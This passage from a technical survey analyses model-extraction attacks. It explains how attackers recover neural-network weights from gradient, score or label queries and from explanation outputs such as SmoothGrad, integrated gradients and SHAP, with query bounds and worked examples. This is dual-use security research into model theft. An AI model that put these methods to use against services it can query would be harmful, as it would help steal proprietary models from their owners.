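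Choosing the midpoints differently would not help in such a case, because the attacker has to query a point on the bump to learn that it exists. The number of queries needed therefore grows in inverse proportion to the bump's width, whereas the number for binary search grows only logarithmically. Later algorithms do not require independent rows. Chen and colleagues' algorithm approximates the network, and Daniely and Granot's excludes a negligible set of exceptional networks.

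### How the change points are spaced

The proof has to show that the change points probably lie within $l$ of the centre of the line and more than $r$ apart. A separate lemma covers each requirement.

The range is the simpler of the two. For a row of length 1, $A_i \cdot u$ and $A_i \cdot v$ are independent standard normal variables, and their ratio follows the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often than a normal distribution does. The lemma bounds how often:

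$$P(|t_i| \ge l) \le \frac{2}{\pi l}.$$

Moving the end ten times further out makes a change point only ten times less likely to lie beyond it, so $l$ must be large.

For the spacing, the lemma states that

$$P(|t_i - t_j| \le r) \le 3^{4/3}\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^{2/3}.$$

The proof writes $t_i - t_j$ as a fraction and shows that the numerator is rarely tiny and the denominator is rarely huge. The bound gets worse as $c$ shrinks, because nearly parallel rows have small $c$ and their boundaries cross the line close together.

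The exponent $2/3$ is pessimistic. If two rows are perpendicular, their change points are independent Cauchy variables, and the probability that they lie within a small distance $r$ of each other is about $r/\pi$. For $r = 0.001$ that is 0.0003, while the lemma's bound is 0.043. The loose bound increases the number of queries the guarantee requires, but the guarantee still holds.

### The constants

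Adding up these probabilities over all units and pairs of units gives the bound on the chance of failure:

$$\delta = 3^{4/3}\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^{2/3} h^2 + \frac{2h}{\pi l}.$$

The paper puts a minus sign between the two terms, apparently by mistake, then sets $l = h^2$ and solves for the resolution. The resulting $r$ is too coarse. With $h = 32$ and a target of $\delta = 0.05$, it gives a failure bound of 0.09. Setting $l = h^2$ also makes small failure probabilities unreachable, because the second term alone is $2/(\pi h)$, or 0.02 for 32 units.

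The theorem survives if the range depends on $\delta$. Giving half of the failure probability to each term yields

$$l = \frac{4h}{\pi\delta}, \qquad r = \frac{c\,\delta^{3/2}}{18\sqrt{2}\,h^3}.$$

Each search halves an interval of length at most $2l$ until it is no longer than $r$, which takes at most

$$\log_2 \frac{2l}{r} = 4\log_2 h + \tfrac{5}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta} + \log_2\frac{1}{c} + 6.02$$

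halvings, rounded up. Multiplying by $h$ searches gives $O(h \log \frac{h}{\delta c})$, which matches the published bound if $c$ is a constant. The hidden term $\log\frac{1}{c}$ is cheap, which is useful because the attacker doesn't know $c$ and has to guess a value that is small enough.

For $h = 32$, $d = 784$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $c = 0.5$, the range is $l = 815$ and the resolution is $r = 6.7 \times 10^{-9}$. The four terms are $20 + 10.8 + 1 + 6.02 = 37.8$, so each search takes at most 38 halvings. Including the queries at the two ends, the total is at most $32 \times 38 + 2 = 1{,}218$ gradient queries for a network with $784 \times 32 + 32 = 25{,}120$ parameters. Using $c = 0.001$ instead would add nine halvings per unit, or 288 queries.

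Many services could not provide such a fine resolution. Near 1, consecutive 32-bit floating-point numbers are about $10^{-7}$ apart, so a model that computes in 32 bits would often round two inputs separated by $r$ to the same value. An actual attack would rarely need such precision. For 32 perpendicular rows, the closest pair of change points is more than 0.004 apart about half the time.

### How few queries could suffice

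The algorithm's query count can't be reduced by much more than its logarithmic factor. The network has $dh + h$ parameters, but rescaling makes $h$ of them redundant, which leaves $dh$ to recover. Each gradient contains $d$ numbers, so the attacker needs at least $h$ gradient queries.

The same limit also follows from perturbing the weights. Suppose the attacker has made only $k < h$ gradient queries, all away from the boundaries, and we change each row from $A_i$ to $A_i + E_i$, with $E_i$ small enough that no unit switches at a queried input. The answers stay the same if, at each queried input, the sum of $w_iE_i$ over the units that are on is zero. This gives $k$ linear equations in $h$ unknown vectors, so there is a nonzero solution, which we can scale down until it is small enough. The original and changed networks then give identical answers to every query so far, so the attacker cannot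 tell them apart.

Milli and colleagues asked whether a network with $k$ layers of $h$ units might need only about $kh$ gradient queries, and left the question open. Their algorithm for one hidden layer uses about 38 times the minimum number of queries in the example above.

### Replacing gradients with scores

The algorithm also works for an attacker who receives only scores. Milli and colleagues estimate each gradient as in the lender's example, by raising one feature at a time by a small step $\eta$ and measuring the change in the score. In a ReLU network this estimate is exact if the original input and all $d$ shifted inputs lie in the same cell. Each row has length 1, so a step of $\eta$ along one feature changes $A_i \cdot x$ by at most $\eta$. The inputs therefore stay in one cell whenever every $|A_i \cdot x|$ is larger than $\eta$.

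If $\eta$ is small enough, a random line probably keeps all the queried points that far from the boundaries. Each gradient then takes $d + 1$ score queries, for a total of $O(dh \log \frac{h}{\delta})$. The table uses $d = 784$, $c = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The score version splits the failure probability equally between the search and the gradient estimates.

| | 32 hidden units | 100 hidden units |
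|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 25,120 | 78,500 |
| Gradient queries, minimum | 32 | 100 |
| Gradient queries, algorithm | about 1,200 | about 4,500 |
| Score queries, minimum | 25,088 | 78,400 |
| Score queries, algorithm | about 1 million | about 3.7 million |

Most of those million scores are unnecessary. During the search, the attacker only needs to know whether the slope along the line has changed, and two scores are enough to measure that slope. The attacker needs full gradients only on either side of each change point. Jagielski and colleagues use this to remove the logarithmic factor and reach $O(dh)$ score queries, which is within a constant factor of the minimum.

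The proof's step size is also too small to use on a computer. For 32 hidden units it is about $6 \times 10^{-16}$. Inputs far along the line have entries in the hundreds or more, where neighbouring 64-bit numbers are about $10^{-13}$ apart, so adding the step would not change the input. Attackers must therefore take larger steps, some of which will cross a boundary. Jagielski and colleagues, who assumed scores with 64-bit precision, found that roughly one in 10,000 of their gradient estimates was wrong.

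### Rounded and noisy gradients

Rounding the gradient of the raw score does little harm to the search. All inputs in a cell have the same gradient, and equal vectors are still equal after rounding, so the attacker never detects a change that isn't there. But the attacker can miss a unit that changes every entry by less than the rounding step. With three decimals, each recovered weight can be off by up to 0.001. For an image with 784 pixels at full brightness, these errors typically add up to about 0.01 in the input to each unit, so the copy is close to the target but no longer exact. Rounding causes more trouble when the service returns the gradient of the probability, because the attacker must divide by $f(1-f)$ before comparing, and rounding errors then make gradients from the same cell look slightly different.

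Taking absolute values of the gradients distorts the differences between them. Suppose a unit with $w_iA_i = (-2, -4)$ switches on, changing the gradient from $(3, 1)$ to $(1, -3)$. The displayed vectors are $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, which differ by $(-2, 2)$. The attacker can still locate the change point, but gets $2$ instead of $-4$ for the second feature.

Random noise is worse because it makes the published algorithm fail without reporting an error. If the service adds fresh noise to every answer, no two gradients are equal. Each search then always finds a difference between the left end and the midpoint, so it keeps the left half every time and ends up at $t = -l$, where the attacker subtracts two gradients from the same cell. Every stored difference is therefore only noise. The built-in check for failure never triggers because none of the $h$ searches encounters equal gradients.

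An attacker can repair this by treating two gradients as different only when they are further apart than noise alone would explain. If the noise in each of 784 entries has standard deviation $\tau$, two gradients from the same cell are about $40\tau$ apart. By a rough calculation, a unit with an output weight above about $20\tau$ would stand out from the noise in a single comparison. Averaging four times as many repeated answers halves this threshold. A service could prevent such averaging by always adding the same noise to the same input, but the attacker could then average over neighbouring inputs in the same cell, since they share a gradient. The repaired attack needs more queries, and the weights it finds are approximate.

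### Averaged gradients

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, which removes the sharp changes that the search depends on. For a row of length 1 and noise with standard deviation $s$ in every feature, $A_i \cdot (x + \text{noise})$ is normally distributed around $A_i \cdot x$ with standard deviation $s$. The unit is therefore on in a fraction $\Phi(A_i \cdot x / s)$ of the noisy copies, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With very many copies, the average is

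$$\hat{M}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \Phi\!\left(\frac{A_i \cdot x}{s}\right) w_i A_i.$$

The raw gradient multiplies each $w_iA_i$ by either 0 or 1, while SmoothGrad multiplies it by a number that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the input crosses the boundary. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) describes SmoothGrad as blurring the gradient with a Gaussian function.

In the worked example with $s = 1$, the average is $(1.500, -0.317)$ at $t = 1$ and $(1.619, -0.368)$ at $t = 1.1$. The difference, $(0.119, -0.051)$, mixes both units, whereas raw gradients on either side of $t = 1$ differ by exactly $(3, 0)$. Since the average changes continuously, two inputs on the line almost never give equal answers, and the search ends up at the left end, as it does with noise. A tolerance doesn't fix this, because the averages at two close inputs are nearly equal even when a boundary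 lies between them. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that two averages differ by at most $G/(2s)$ times the distance between their inputs, where $G$ is the largest size of the gradient.

A real service averages a limited number of copies, which adds randomness. With 50 copies, the fraction of copies in which a unit is on has a standard error of up to 0.07. Agarwal and colleagues show that the number of copies needed grows with the inverse square of the desired error.

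If the network has no biases and the service accepts large inputs, the attacker can easily get around SmoothGrad by scaling inputs up. Multiplying an input by 100 leaves it in the same cell but moves it 100 times further from every boundary, while the noise stays the same size. At the input $(0.25, -0.75)$ with $s = 1$, the average gradient is $(1.80, -0.45)$. At $(25, -75)$ it is $(3, 0)$, the raw gradient of that cell, because practically none of the noisy copies cross a boundary. Inputs closer to a boundary need a larger factor. A limit on input size, such as a fixed range of pixel values, prevents this.

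Even then, every SmoothGrad answer is a weighted sum of the vectors $w_iA_i$, however few noisy copies the service uses, so all answers lie in the $h$-dimensional space that the rows $A_i$ span. An attacker with $h$ linearly independent answers knows that space exactly. For 784 pixels and 32 hidden units, 32 such answers are enough to identify 752 independent input directions that don't affect the model's output.

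*Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Shallow Neural Networks by Fewest Samples* (Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies, 2018) proves that, for networks with one hidden layer and no more units than inputs, knowing the space spanned by the rows reduces the problem from a function of $d$ variables to a function of $h$ variables. If the attacker knows this space only approximately, the resulting error in the output is at most proportional to the error in the space. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) finds a similar pattern in deeper networks with polynomial units, where the number of score queries depends on $d$ only in the step that recovers this space.

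Finding the individual rows inside the space takes another step. Fornasier and colleagues use second derivatives, which are weighted sums of the matrices $A_iA_i^{\top}$, and search their span for matrices of rank one, each of which gives a row up to its sign. This fails on a plain ReLU network, because its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. SmoothGrad answers, however, change between nearby inputs, and their rate of change is the second derivative of the blurred network. The averaging that defeats the binary search could therefore, in principle, make this other attack possible, although rounding and sampling errors in real answers would make the second derivatives hard to estimate.

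## Exact recovery from scores or labels alone

How much gradients help an attacker depends on how well the attacker could do without them. For a network with 32 hidden units, the score version of the two-layer algorithm needs about a million queries for its proof to hold, but practical attacks need fewer. Cryptographers have done much of the work on practical attacks since *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) compared a network's weights to the secret key of a cipher. Engineers design ciphers so that an opponent who chooses the inputs and sees the outputs still can't work out the key. Nobody designs neural networks with that aim, so it would be surprising if they resisted the same kind of attack.

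### How scores reveal one unit

The attacks all look for critical points, which are inputs at which a single hidden unit switches on or off. Jagielski and colleagues search along a random line, as Milli and colleagues did, but without halving an interval dozens of times. They measure the score and its slope at both ends of an interval, extend the two straight lines, and compute where they meet. If only one unit switches in the interval, it switches at that point, and they check with one more query that the score there matches the prediction. Otherwise they split the interval and try again.

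In the worked example of the previous section, the score along the line is 0 up to $t = 1$, rises with slope 3 until $t = 2$, and then rises with slope 1. For the interval from $t = 0$ to $t = 1.8$, the two extended lines meet at $t = 1$, which is the correct point. For the interval from $t = 0$ to $t = 4$, they meet at $t = -1$, which is outside the interval, so more than one unit must switch within it. Each test takes five score queries, regardless of how precisely the attacker wants to locate the switch.

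The attacker then measures the unit's row at the critical point $x$. A small step $\epsilon$ in some direction $\Delta$, and an equal step back, give the second difference

$$\frac{f(x+\epsilon\Delta)+f(x-\epsilon\Delta)-2f(x)}{\epsilon}.$$

The linear parts of the score cancel, leaving only the contribution of the unit that switches at $x$. Suppose this unit adds $2\max(3x_1 - 4x_2, 0)$ to the score. Steps along the first feature give 6 and steps along the second give 8, twice the sizes of the two weights. To find whether the weights have the same sign, the attacker steps along both features at once. The result is 2, not 14, so the signs differ and the row is proportional to $(6, -8)$ or $(-6, 8)$.

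With $d$ features, this takes about $4d$ score queries per unit, or 3,136 for a 784-pixel image. Two gradient queries, one on each side of the boundary, can replace all of them. The two gradients differ by $(6, -8)$, which already has the correct relative signs.

The attacker still doesn't know on which side of its boundary each unit is active. When there are fewer units than features, Jagielski and colleagues solve for an input at which every unit receives zero. They then move the input so that one unit receives $1$ or $-1$ while the others still receive zero. The score changes only when that unit switches on, which reveals its sign. A least-squares fit to scores the attacker already has then gives the weights of the last layer.

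They tested the attack on networks with 16 to 512 hidden units that classify MNIST digits or the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Copies of the smaller MNIST networks agreed with their targets on all 10,000 test images, and copies of the larger ones disagreed on only two. On CIFAR-10, agreement was 100 per cent for models with fewer than 200,000 parameters and above 99 per cent for larger ones.

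### Two-layer networks of any width

The two algorithms from 2021 that don't require linearly independent rows don't require gradient queries either. Chen and colleagues cut a line into many equal intervals, estimate the gradient in each from scores, and compute the differences between these gradients. They then use linear regression to assemble a network from the differences. The boundaries of nearly identical units can be too close together for any search to separate, but a few units can imitate a whole cluster of them. The method therefore works for every network with one hidden layer, in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows as a fixed power of the network's size and of the accuracy wanted. The error bound is an average over normally distributed inputs, so the copy can be far off in regions where inputs rarely fall.

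Daniely and Granot get an exact copy by avoiding the sign problem. For any number $z$,

$$\max(z, 0) = z + \max(-z, 0),$$

so giving a unit the wrong sign changes the network's output only by a linear function. The attacker can choose all the signs arbitrarily and correct the total error at the end with one linear term, which takes $d+1$ scores or a single gradient query. For $h$ units they need $O(h \log\frac{1}{\delta} + dh)$ score queries, where $\delta$ now measures how close the network comes to a degenerate case. This is of the same order as the number of parameters.

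The bump function from the previous section is one of the exceptional networks their proof leaves out, because the formula for the score is identical on both sides of the bump. Almost any change to the weights makes the two formulas differ, and a binary search can then detect the difference. But the changes they consider can be as small as $2^{-d}$, which is about $10^{-236}$ for 784 pixels. Adding a number that small to an ordinary 64-bit weight leaves the weight unchanged, so the theorem applies to exact arithmetic.

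### Peeling off layers

The boundary of a unit in the second hidden layer bends wherever a first-layer unit switches, so the attacker can't treat it as one flat surface. But once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute its outputs for any input and treat them as the inputs of a smaller network. Carlini and colleagues call this peeling off a layer and repeat it until they reach the output.

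For a unit $i$ in a deeper layer, the second difference at a critical point equals

$$g\,\lvert A_i F \Delta\rvert.$$

Here $A_i$ is the row the attacker wants, and the matrix $F$ maps a small change in the input to the resulting change in the outputs of the layer before the unit. The attacker can compute $F$ from the layers already recovered. $g$ is the unit's effect on the score through the later layers. Measuring along many directions $\Delta$ gives enough equations to solve for $A_i$ up to scale. An attacker who can see gradients gets the whole vector $gA_iF$, up to sign, from a single subtraction.

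A unit in the previous layer that is off at the critical point outputs zero, so the measurement does not reveal the weight attached to it. The attacker therefore has to combine several critical points that belong to the same unit in the current layer, and can identify them because they produce matching rows. Critical points from deeper layers usually produce rows that match no others.

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on networks with one to three hidden layers. They assumed the attacker knows the architecture, can send any input, and receives a single score with 64-bit precision. In the table, the layer sizes run from input to output, and the weights exclude biases.

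| Layer sizes | Weights | Score queries | Scores per weight | Largest error in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784, 32, 1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 24 | $8 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 784, 128, 1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 30 | $1.4 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 10, 10, 10, 1 | 210 | 66,000 | 312 | $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| 40, 20, 10, 10, 1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 206 | $7 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 80, 40, 20, 1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 92 | $1.1 \times 10^{-12}$ |

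On the 32-unit network, the attack of Jagielski and colleagues used about 301,000 scores, half as many as the other attack. However, the largest error in a weight was 0.31, and the copy's output was off by up to 23 on valid inputs. The other attack kept the output error below $10^{-8}$ on the same architecture.

For 32 hidden units, the guarantee for the gradient algorithm requires at most about 1,200 queries, compared with 301,000 to 602,000 scores, a reduction by a factor of roughly 250 to 500. Since a gradient replaces at most $d+1$ precise scores, the reduction is smaller for networks with fewer inputs, and falls to a factor of about 11 for the network with ten inputs.

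### Signs, unknown architectures and convolutions

The linear correction that makes signs irrelevant in a two-layer network fails in deeper ones, because the attacker needs the true outputs of each layer to compute the inputs of the next. Carlini and colleagues could test signs directly only in layers with no more units than the space of inputs reaching them has dimensions. For wider layers they tried every combination of signs, about $10^{12}$ for 40 units.

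In 2024 Canales-Martínez and other cryptographers replaced this guessing with a polynomial-time method. They move the input slightly in a direction that changes the target unit's input much more than the other units' inputs. The score tends to change more on the side where the unit is on, so they decide the sign by a vote over many critical points. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reviews later tests in which this vote regularly got some signs wrong, and adding more critical points rarely helped. A single wrong sign can ruin the recovery of every later layer. Gradients on both sides of the boundary would supply the slopes for the vote without further queries, but the vote could still be wrong.

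An attacker also doesn't need to know the architecture. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) guess a layer's width, starting from one unit and adding one at a time, and run part of the attack for each guess. If the guess is three units too large, the rows they recover for the next layer end in exactly three zeros, because the extra units don't exist and so have no effect on that layer. Sign recovery gives a second check, since a test that compares the scores at selected inputs succeeds only at the correct width. They recovered whole networks from raw scores this way, including some with hidden layers wider than their inputs.

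In a convolutional network, each unit takes input from a small patch of the image, and all the units of one filter share the same weights. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, use these properties to read the architecture off the recovered rows. The positions of the nonzero weights show the size of the patch and how far it moves between units, and repeated values show which units belong to the same filter. They report exactly recovering the architecture of every model they tested with few extra queries, whether the service returned scores or only labels.

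Other attacks use different outputs or target different kinds of units. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) recovers rows from several of a network's outputs at once instead of a single score. Chen, Dong and colleagues attack networks with PReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a learned slope instead of replacing them with zero. Their attack also works when the service returns only the few highest class probabilities.

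### Labels alone

If the service returns only the predicted class, the attacker can't measure a slope. But the decision boundary between two classes is flat inside each cell and bends where it crosses the boundary of a hidden unit, so an attacker can find hidden units' boundaries by following the decision boundary and looking for bends. In 2025 Carlini and a different group of co-authors used this to build what they claimed was the first label-only attack to run in polynomial time. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) had described an earlier attack that worked on fewer kinds of network and took exponential time.

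One bend is not enough to recover a row, because labels show only which way each flat piece of the decision boundary faces, not how steeply the scores change across it. The bend therefore only confines the row to the plane spanned by the directions that its two flat pieces face. A second bend from the same first-layer unit gives a second plane, and the two planes generally intersect in a single line, which is the direction of the row.

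This takes many more queries than using gradients. To find the direction a flat piece faces in 784 dimensions, the attacker has to locate roughly 784 points on it. If each point takes 40 halvings, the attacker needs about 31,000 labels, or 63,000 for the two pieces that meet at a bend. Once the attacker has found the bend, two gradient queries would suffice, provided they cover both competing classes.

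Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute the claim that extraction from labels alone takes polynomial time. That claim assumes that the attacker can find bends for every unit with a reasonable number of queries. They trained networks that classify accurately and found units that stayed on, or stayed off, throughout a large number of queries. As the networks got deeper, some units needed exponentially many queries before they switched.

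If a unit never switches for any input, no number of queries will show its boundary. An attacker can ignore units that are always off, since they contribute nothing to the output. But leaving out the always-on units, which the paper calls persistent, introduces errors into every later layer.

Their remedy, cross-layer extraction, relies on the fact that an always-on unit acts as a linear function. Its weights therefore appear, mixed with others, in the rows of the next layer, where bends are easier to find. The resulting copy matches the target as long as the always-on units stay on and the dead ones stay off, which weakens the goal from full functional equivalence to equivalence on almost all inputs. The copy need not have the target's exact weights. An attacker with gradients faces the same difficulty, because a unit that never switches adds the same linear term on both sides of every boundary.

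Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) then assembled a complete attack in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, replacing the step that had taken the most work, which was finding each unit's sign. Previously, an attacker determined a unit's sign by walking along the decision boundary in both directions from a bend and measuring which side reached the next switch sooner, repeating this for 100 to 1,000 bends per unit. The new method needs no extra queries. It measures the angle between the unit's row and each of the two flat pieces of the boundary that meet at a bend, and relies on this angle varying more from bend to bend on the side where the unit is on. In an MNIST classifier with five hidden layers of 128 units, 50 bends per unit gave the correct sign for 506 of 510 units.

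They ran the whole attack, using only labels, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 units. The copies agreed with their targets on more than 98 per cent of 100,000 random inputs. This is better evidence than the same figure on test images would be, because copies made by imitation usually do worst on random inputs. The networks are small, however, with about 14,000 parameters if they take full 784-pixel images. Carlini and his co-authors had also demonstrated a complete label-only attack, but on an artificial network whose weights they constructed rather than trained.

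### Depth remains a problem even with gradients

In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) modified the code of the 2025 label-only attack so that several stages could read the target's exact gradients, the outputs of its hidden units and the true weights of earlier layers. They then attacked ReLU networks and Leaky ReLU networks, whose units let a small fraction of a negative input through.

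On the largest artificial network, the attack recovered 51 to 57 units of the deepest hidden layer in the Leaky ReLU version, depending on the random seed of the search. In the ReLU version, it recovered none with any of the eight seeds. A likely reason is that inactive ReLU units block all the information passing through them, so each bend deep in the network reveals only part of a row, whereas Leaky ReLU lets some of every signal through. Inexact derivatives can't explain the failure, because the attacker could read the gradients directly.

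The experiment's code looks for units only where their boundaries cross a decision boundary. An attacker with gradients would not need to limit the search this way, so the experiment does not prove that gradients are useless for deep networks. The advantage of Leaky ReLU did not hold for every architecture and layer.

A copy can agree closely with its target's labels without accurately recovering its parameters. After training on their targets' labels, copies of the two smallest networks agreed with them on 98.9 to 99.9 per cent of 5,000 inputs. When the search for signs could not use the target's true weights, it found less accurate signs, but the final agreement was still high. On two CIFAR-10 classifiers, agreement was only 56 and 58 per cent.

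Deeper networks are also harder to recover by measuring a device's power consumption while it runs the model, but for a different reason. The data inside a network become less varied from layer to layer, which makes candidate weights harder to distinguish. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated such an attack with no measurement noise. The attack needed 5,000 recordings for an eight-layer network and 20,000 for one with 11 layers, and 200,000 were not enough for one with 21 layers.

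### Precision, width and hidden regions

Most score-based attacks assume 64-bit arithmetic, but deployed models often use 16 bits. Qaiss and colleagues point out that the polynomial-time attacks therefore don't apply to the 16-bit convolutional networks they study. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are 0.0078 apart, so rounding can shift a score by up to 0.0039. The second difference can add up to four such errors, and dividing by a step of 0.01 then gives an error of up to 1.6 in the estimated weight. A larger step would reduce this error but be more likely to cross another unit's boundary.

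Gradients should be much less sensitive to rounding. The input gradient of a raw score depends only on the weights and on which units are active, so its computed value is the same throughout a cell, even in 16 bits. Neighbouring 16-bit numbers between 1 and 2 are only about 0.001 apart, and the attacker doesn't have to divide by a small step, which would magnify the rounding error. Query counts don't include this advantage, which may matter more on a real service than the several-hundredfold difference in queries.

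Chen, Dong and colleagues found that the attacks that use second differences fail on highly expansive networks, whose hidden layers are much wider than the input. This is probably because the attacker has too few equations. A critical point gives at most $d$ independent numbers, where $d$ is the input dimension, so with ten inputs and 50 active units in the previous layer, the attacker has ten equations for 50 unknown weights. Gradients would not remove this limit, because a pair of gradients contains the same ten numbers.

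Some networks are hard to copy whatever method the attacker uses. Jagielski and colleagues prove that for any $k$ there are networks of width $3k$ that take about $p^k$ score queries to extract, where $p$ is the number of values each input feature can take. These networks return zero except on at most a fraction $p^{-k}$ of the input space, and the attacker has to find that part by trial. With 8-bit pixels and $k = 10$, a network of width 30 would require about $10^{24}$ queries. Gradients wouldn't help, because they are also zero wherever the output is constantly zero.

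The theorem implies that every efficient attack needs some assumption that excludes such networks. Ordinary networks may still be vulnerable, since nobody expects training to produce one like this by accident. But a developer could add a hidden region on purpose, and a copy that was correct everywhere else would probably miss it.

### Recovering $k$ layers from $kh$ gradients

Milli and colleagues left open whether about $kh$ gradient queries are enough for $k$ hidden layers of $h$ units, and nobody appears to have answered this. Daniely and Granot prove that a polynomial number of scores is enough for most networks with two hidden layers, if the first layer has no more units than there are inputs and the second is sufficiently wide. They don't count gradient queries. For deeper networks, *Beyond Overparameterization* proves that an attacker can recover all the weights with roughly $d^{L^2}$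 scores, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $L$ is the number of layers. But the proof is for units that raise their input to an even power, and it requires nonnegative weights after the first layer. With $L = 3$ and 784 inputs, $d^{L^2}$ is about $10^{26}$.

The practical attacks suggest that the current method can't recover a network with only $kh$ gradient queries. The network with layers of 80, 40, 20 and 1 has 60 hidden units, so the target is about 60 gradient queries. Carlini and colleagues used 371,000 scores. Even if all of these went into estimating gradients, at 81 scores each, they would correspond to about 4,600 gradient queries.

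Much of that excess comes from the search, which a better algorithm might shorten. Another part comes from peeling itself. If half of a 128-unit layer is off at any critical point, seven critical points of the same unit in the next layer still leave about one of its weights unobserved on average, so the attacker needs around ten. Ten gradient queries per unit instead of one would still be few, but reaching $kh$ would require a method that gets a complete row from a single crossing or recovers many units from the same gradient.

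## What integrated gradients and SHAP values determine

Many explanation tools return integrated gradients or SHAP values instead of raw gradients. Both methods divide the difference in output between the input and a reference among the features, and each feature's share is called its attribution. An attribution depends on how the model behaves far from the input as well as near it, so an attacker needs extra algebra to recover parameters from it. This algebra works for almost any model with integrated gradients, but only for some models with SHAP.

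### Two ways to divide a difference

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients because a gradient can be zero for a feature that clearly matters. Their example is the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(1-x, 0)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although moving from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Their method therefore averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input $r$ to the input $x$:

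$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(r + \alpha(x - r)\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the attribution is 1. In general, the attributions of all features add up to $f(x) - f(r)$, a property called completeness. The paper recommends a reference at which the output is close to zero, such as a black image. It approximates the integral with an average over evenly spaced points on the line, and reports that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5 per cent of its value.

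Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Here the members are the $d$ features. The earnings $v(S)$ of a set $S$ are the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their values from the input and the others take their values from background data, often a sample of the training set. Then

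$$\mathrm{SHAP}_i(x) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$ in a random order. A SHAP value is therefore the average change in the output when feature $i$ is added to the features before it. The values add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output on the background data. Lundberg and Lee's explanations include that average as a constant, $\phi_0$, so a complete explanation adds up to $f(x)$.

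Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ slightly differently. Their definition draws the missing features from their distribution *given* the known ones, which is hard to compute, so they used the simpler version in practice. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) reports that the most common implementation also uses the simpler version. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive explanation has three desirable properties, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) later corrected their proof. But as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the result holds only once $v$ is fixed, and the choice of $v$ affects what an attacker can learn.

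### Linear models

For $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ the gradient is $w$ everywhere on the line, so the integral equals $w_i$. For SHAP, adding feature $i$ to a set replaces its background average $m_i$ with $x_i$. This changes the output by $w_i(x_i - m_i)$ whatever the other features are, so the average over all sets is the same number. Therefore

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = w_i(x_i - r_i), \qquad \mathrm{SHAP}_i = w_i(x_i - m_i).$$

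Lundberg and Lee state the SHAP formula and credit earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. They also give $\phi_0 = b$, but $\phi_0$ must equal $w \cdot m + b$ to meet their requirement that the explanation add up to $f(x)$. Neither the original integrated gradients paper nor the original SHAP paper considers an attacker. The recovery formulas that follow are derived from the two definitions and are not published attacks.

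An attacker who knows the reference can recover all the weights from one answer by dividing each attribution by $x_i - r_i$. Without the reference, the attacker needs a second answer. Suppose the lender's service explains the raw score and returns $(1, -1, 1)$ for the applicant $(1, 2, 2)$ and $(3, -2, 1.5)$ for $(2, 3, 3)$. Each feature rose by 1, so the difference between the answers, $(2, -1, 0.5)$, is the weight vector. The reference is then $r_i = x_i - \mathrm{IG}_i / w_i$, which gives $(0.5, 1, 0)$. The first applicant's score is 0.5 and the weighted sum of their features is 1, so the bias is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. The same arithmetic works for SHAP, with the background averages in place of the reference.

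Recovering weights from these attributions differs from using raw gradients in two ways. First, a feature equal to its reference value gets an attribution of zero whatever its weight, so the attacker must choose inputs that differ from the reference in every feature. Second, precision improves with distance from the reference, so an attacker who is allowed to send extreme values can nearly eliminate the effect of rounding. If the service rounds to three decimals, a feature 0.1 away from its reference gives its weight to within 0.005, and one 100 away gives it to within 0.000005.

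Displays of integrated gradients can also leak more than saliency maps that keep only the largest colour value at each pixel. Sundararajan and colleagues aggregate the attributions over the colours. If they do this by adding them up, and the reference is black, an attacker can recover all 150,528 weights of a model for 224 by 224 images from three maps, by sending an all-red, an all-green and an all-blue image. Each map contains the weights for one colour.

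The formula for SHAP fails if the service uses the conditional version of $v$. Take a model $f(x) = 2x_1$ and background data in which $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ and both average zero. Knowing $x_2$ is then as informative as knowing $x_1$, so an applicant with $x_1 = x_2 = 3$ gets the attributions $(3, 3)$. An attacker who applies the linear formula obtains the weights $(1, 1)$ instead of $(2, 0)$, and the copy agrees with the target only where the two features are equal.

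### When the service explains a probability

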